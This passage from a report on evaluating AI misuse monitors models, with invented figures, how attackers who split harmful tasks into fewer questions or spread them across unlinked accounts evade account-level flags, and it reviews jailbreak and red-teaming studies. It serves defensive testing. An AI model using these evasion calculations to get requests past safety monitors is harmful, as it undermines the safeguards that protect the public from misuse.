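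Planted campaigns avoid this bias because the developer knows how many there are, but they include only attacks the testers thought of. The developer should have some testers plan campaigns without seeing past investigations. If everyone starts from published cases, the test will mostly measure whether reviewers can catch the same kinds of attacker again.

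## Finding the model strength at which monitoring fails

To find out when they will need a better monitor, the organisers have to test the contest's current one with several stand-ins of increasing strength. A test with one stand-in can show only that the monitor works with an assistant that has a little more knowledge, or that it fails with one that has a great deal more.

### How quickly a monitor could weaken

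Fewer questions can make a large difference even to a monitor that judges each question as well as before. Suppose each of the cheat's questions has a 10% chance of looking suspicious, independently of the rest, and the monitor flags an account at its second suspicious question. An account that asks n questions escapes if none of them looks suspicious or only one does, so

chance of a flag = 1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

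With 40 questions, the chance that none looks suspicious is 1.5% and the chance that exactly one does is 6.6%, so the chance of a flag is 92%. If she spreads the questions evenly over five accounts that the organisers can't link, she asks eight from each, and each account has an 81.3% chance of avoiding a flag. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.813⁵, or 36%, so the chance of at least one flag is 64%.

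| Questions needed | Chance of a flag on one account | Chance of any flag on five unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 92% | 64% |
| 20 | 61% | 24% |
| 10 | 26% | 5% |

The rows differ only in the number of questions. The monitor would do as well against 10 questions from one account as against 40 only if each of the 10 looked suspicious about 36% of the time. Questions that each ask for more may look more suspicious, but perhaps not that much more.

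Real questions share a subject and a writer, so they aren't independent, and a monitor that misses one will probably miss the next. Suppose half of all cheats are careful, and their questions each look suspicious 2% of the time, compared with 18% for the careless half. The average is still 10%, but the chance of a flag on one account is now 59% with 40 questions, 48% with 20 and 29% with 10. The chance falls more slowly than it would with independent questions because the monitor already misses about four in five careful cheats when they ask 40. Dependence can also help a monitor that reads the whole history, since the tenth question may look more suspicious alongside the other nine.

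A flag doesn't necessarily stop the campaign either. If the cheat can ask five more questions before anyone acts on a flag, the monitor has to flag her at least five questions before the end. If she uses one account and the questions are independent, the chance of that is 88% with 40 questions, 45% with 20 and 8% with 10. If she uses five unlinked accounts, she may lose only the one that is flagged. Even when she asks 40 questions, the monitor flags fewer than one of the five accounts on average, and she can move a flagged account's remaining questions to the others.

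### Several stand-ins and one monitor

The organisers can make a series of stand-ins by giving copies of this year's assistant larger and larger shares of the same added documents, with each share including everything in the smaller ones. They keep the monitor, its threshold, the tasks and the testers' budget the same. Each tester should use the assistants in a random order and never attempt the same task twice. Otherwise, gains from practice could be mistaken for an effect of the added documents.

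They then plot one point for each assistant. The horizontal axis shows help per fragment, which is the average grade experts give the assistant's answers to a common set of fragments. The vertical axis shows attack success before detection, which is the share of attempts that reach the harmful outcome before the organisers stop them.

Plotting measured help is better than plotting the number of added documents because a stand-in may learn little from a thousand pages. It also lets the organisers place next year's real assistant on the same plot. Once that assistant exists, experts can grade its answers to the common fragments in a few days, long before a full monitoring test could finish. The experts should regrade some of the old answers at the same time to check that their standards haven't shifted.

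Here are invented results from 200 attempts with each assistant. The organisers decided beforehand that the monitor fails if more than 10% of attempts succeed before detection. For the third column, they recorded flags but never acted on them. The brackets in the other two columns give 95% confidence intervals.

| Assistant | Help per fragment (0 to 10) | Success with no monitoring | Success before detection, current monitor | Success before detection, upgraded monitor |
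|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's | 3.0 | 30% | 5% (3–9%) | 2% (1–5%) |
| Weak stand-in | 3.9 | 42% | 8% (5–13%) | 3% (1–6%) |
| Medium stand-in | 5.2 | 55% | 17% (12–23%) | 7% (4–11%) |
| Strong stand-in | 6.4 | 66% | 35% (29–42%) | 16% (12–22%) |

The current monitor clearly passes with this year's assistant and fails with the medium stand-in. The result for the weak stand-in is inconclusive because its interval includes 10%. The failing strength is therefore between 3.0 and 5.2. A straight line between the second and third points crosses 10% at about 4.2, but reporting only that number would greatly overstate the test's precision. The grades are uncertain too, and if the ranges for two neighbouring stand-ins overlap heavily, the organisers haven't really tested two different strengths.

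The third column helps show whether more attempts succeed because the monitor is weaker or because the assistant is more helpful. With this year's assistant, the monitor lets through one in six of the attempts that would succeed without it. At that rate, 7% of attempts would succeed with the weak stand-in. The actual figure is 8%, so most of the rise from this year's assistant comes from the stand-in being more helpful. With the strong stand-in, the same rate would give 11%, but 35% succeed, so the monitor has become much less effective.

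The organisers should also record how far each attempt had got when the monitor caught it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did this for attacks on computer systems, using the same monitor and instructions for every kind of attack. The monitor typically caught attackers who split the task within a single conversation just as they were gaining access, but attackers who spread the work over several accounts could complete nearly the whole break-in first. A comparison of stand-ins might show a similar shift towards later detection before the share of successful attempts changes much.

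Small changes in definition can shift the model strength at which monitoring fails. When Pramod and colleagues widened their window for a timely flag by four messages, the share of timely flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for each of five monitors, but their ranking stayed the same. Such a change would probably move the point at which a curve crosses 10%, even if it didn't affect the ranking.

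Grading errors can make the measured curve flatter than the true one. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of AI models, checked its automatic graders against people's judgements of 600 responses. The graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). With these error rates, the organisers would measure true success rates of 5% and 35% as about 6% and 28%. They can correct for this by having people check a sample of the grades for each assistant, since the error rates may differ between assistants.

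### Upgrading the monitor

The provider will probably improve its monitor before the stronger model arrives, so testing only the current monitor may be too pessimistic. The organisers should repeat the whole comparison with the best monitor they could have running by then. In the invented results, the upgraded monitor clearly passes up to a help score of 3.9 and clearly fails only at 6.4, a gain of roughly one step in the series of stand-ins.

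The simple calculation gives a similar result. If an upgrade to the monitor doubles the chance that each of the cheat's questions looks suspicious, from 10% to 20%, the chance of a flag on one account is 93% with 20 questions and 62% with 10. The old monitor's results were almost the same with 40 and 20 questions, so doubling the monitor's sensitivity makes up for halving the number of questions. If an assistant halves the number again, the monitor would need another upgrade.

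Such an upgrade is useful only if it doesn't flag more honest customers. The organisers could double the sensitivity just by lowering the threshold, but more honest questions would then look suspicious. Suppose an honest customer asks 100 questions, and the share that look suspicious rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Her chance of being flagged, which takes two suspicious questions, rises from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The organisers should therefore set both monitors to the same false-positive rate per account before comparing them, and check that rate again with each stand-in.

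In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, letting Llama 3.1 70B read the whole history raised its AUC nearly three times as much as switching to the newer Qwen3.6 without the history would have. Supplying the benchmark's list of policies to a safety classifier helped even less. A provider should therefore probably let its monitor read more of the history before switching to a newer model.

### Ways to reach a wrong verdict

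A weak stand-in can make any monitor look durable. If the stand-in learned almost nothing from the added documents, testers will need as many questions as before, and the monitor will catch them as often. Testers can recognize this problem when help per fragment and success without monitoring barely rise from one stand-in to the next. Similar monitor performance across the stand-ins is evidence of durability only over the range of help they covered.

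The monitor's builders may have tuned it on the same attacks that the organisers use to test it. To check, the organisers can set aside tasks that the builders never see and compare the monitor's results on those tasks with its results on the rest. Sun, Zhao and colleagues chose their thresholds on one group of task families and measured the results on others. They also kept back 11 further families that they never used for training, tuning or selection. When a threshold blocked too many honest requests on new tasks, they recorded the excess and rejected the setting instead of adjusting it.

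Tuning can also distort the comparison between assistants. If the builders tuned the monitor on attacks that used this year's assistant, it will do unusually well at the left of the plot, and the curve will seem to rise steeply even if knowledge makes little difference. New attacks with this year's assistant would reveal this, because the monitor would miss more of them.

Attacks that testers have used to repair a monitor can no longer measure how good it is. The testers in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' study helped shape the final monitor, so a developer who did the same would need new testers for the final measurement.

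Testers who don't adapt will also make the monitor look better than it is. In one of Sun, Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that stuck to one approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while an automated attacker that learned only from whether each request got through succeeded 99.4% of the time. The organisers should suspect that testers aren't adapting if success doesn't rise with extra hours and retries, or if testers ask the same number of questions whichever assistant they have.

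A weak attacker may also hide differences between assistants. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues improved their automated attacker and ran it again on the same seven protected models. Its success rate rose from 52% to 69% against o3 and from 45% to 51% against GPT-5, but hardly changed against o3-mini. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 therefore grew from about 7 points to 18. Testers who can't exploit a stronger assistant could likewise make the whole curve too flat.

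A large number of attempts can make the results look more certain than they are if many of the attempts are variations on a few tasks. Suppose the 200 attempts with each assistant come from 20 families of ten similar cakes, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. A standard correction is to divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 3.7, so the 200 attempts carry about as much information as 54 independent ones.

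With 54 attempts, the interval for this year's assistant widens from 3–9% to 2–14%, and the medium stand-in's from 12–23% to 9–29%. Both now include 10%, so the only clear verdict left for the current monitor is that it fails with the strong stand-in. A simple check is to leave out one family at a time and see whether the verdict changes. Repeating the same tasks won't settle the two unclear verdicts.

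Published studies face the same limit. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues ran each of 50 attack tasks five times, with new harmless traffic each time, so their 250 runs cover only 50 tasks. Sun, Zhao and colleagues replayed their tasks many times but calculated the uncertainty in their main evaluation from 19 clusters of related tasks. Timm and colleagues make a related correction when they estimate the cost of finding a successful attack, counting ten successes that are minor variations on one idea as little more than one.

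The last mistake is to extend the curve beyond the strongest stand-in. In the first example, a straight line through the results for 40 and 20 questions from one account predicts a 37% chance of a flag with five questions, but the true figure is 8%. If she needs only one question, this monitor can't flag her, because it needs at least two to raise a flag.

This mistake is easy to detect once the new model exists, because its help per fragment will lie to the right of every point on the plot. If experts grade next year's assistant at 7.5, the organisers know that the current monitor fails at 6.4 and have no reason to expect it to work at 7.5. If the monitor had passed at 6.4, they would still need to test it at 7.5.

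### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

A plot of attack success doesn't reveal how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how many people try and how soon they give up. Clymer and colleagues include both in their example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. They begin with testers trying to get harmful requests answered, which gives the time that evading the safeguards takes. Experts then estimate the other quantities in

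risk per year = N × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where N is the expected number of attempts a year, H is the expected harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t, and f(t) describes how attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates this risk with the protected model and again with no model at all, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

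The testers' results are used to calculate p(t). Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model sends Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests adds E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce risk because some attackers give up before then.

For example, suppose an attacker needs 40 answers, gets one a day, and has a 30% chance of success after getting them all. If 40% of attackers persist for 40 days, an unprotected model gives an average success rate of 12%. Testers find that the safeguards add a day and a half per request, so getting all the answers takes 100 days. Only 5% of attackers persist that long, so the average falls to 1.5%. If 1% would have succeeded without the model, the safeguarded model adds half a percentage point.

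Now suppose an attacker using the stand-in needs only 20 answers. Getting each request past the safeguards takes as long as before, so the total is 50 days. If 30% of attackers persist for 50 days, the average success rate is 9% and the model adds eight percentage points. The added risk has grown sixteenfold, although testers would report that each request is as hard to get through as before. If the monitor also flags fewer accounts because the campaign is shorter, attackers lose less time to bans. If that loss falls from one and a half days per request to one, the total falls to 40 days and the average success rate rises to 12%, the same as for the present model with no safeguards.

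A developer could use a stand-in to recalculate the parts of the estimate that depend on the model, though Clymer and colleagues don't discuss stand-ins. Testers would get a new p(t) from the stand-in's unprotected version and measure E(r) again with the monitor running. The developer would also have to drop the assumptions that safeguards leave the attacker's requests unchanged and that attackers want a fixed number of answers a day. Tests on a stand-in can't determine how many attempts attackers would make or how much time they would be willing to spend, and both could change if a stronger model makes an attempt look easier.

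Results from a stand-in could also change how quickly the developer must respond. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer has one month to repair failing safeguards or restrict access. They simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards and found that, with their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit. If attackers need half as long with a stronger model, the margin between those two periods may shrink. They say it is hard to make a case like theirs where a few requests could cause great harm, and they leave harms that develop too quickly for a response as an open problem. If the central hypothesis is right, more threats fall into that group as models improve.

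They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. In the invented example above, the result depends heavily on guesses about how many attackers would persist for 50 or 100 days. The estimate is more useful for comparing the present model with a stand-in than for predicting the number of successful attacks. A developer could also use the comparison to set a release rule, such as having the upgraded monitor running before releasing any model whose help per fragment exceeds 3.0.

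### What existing tests cover

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues describe, sets a minimum level of resistance to common jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or presenting a request to get past a model's safeguards. Each test is a single message, sometimes with follow-up messages written in advance, and the standard leaves out attacks that change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the conversation's history, because harmful intent may be spread over several turns, but the standard doesn't test whether a provider connects separate conversations or accounts.

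The choice of requests also keeps split tasks out. One of the standard's two sets contains technical requests that are harmful in themselves, and the researchers avoided any that simple rephrasing could make harmless. The other set contains requests with plainly harmful aims. Neither set is likely to contain many fragments of split tasks, since those look acceptable on their own. In tests in mid-July 2026, no jailbreak worked reliably across a whole subject against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about disguised harmful requests, but a provider with no account-level monitoring could get the same result.

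No published test appears to combine account-level monitoring with a stand-in given extra harmful knowledge. The best-known studies each cover only part of this combination, though a developer may have run such a test privately, or this report may have missed a little-known paper.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues come closest to finding the model strength at which monitoring fails. They measured how much seven released models helped an attacker, and they built an account-level monitor. But they tested the monitor on simulated accounts and gave it only the requests, so differences between the seven models' answers couldn't affect its results. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues ran a monitor against working attacks, but they varied the kind of attack and used GPT-5.2 as the strong model in their distributed attacks. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 but didn't use a monitor.

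The curve in this section is therefore hypothetical. Nobody has published even two points on it for a real account-level monitor while varying only the model's knowledge.
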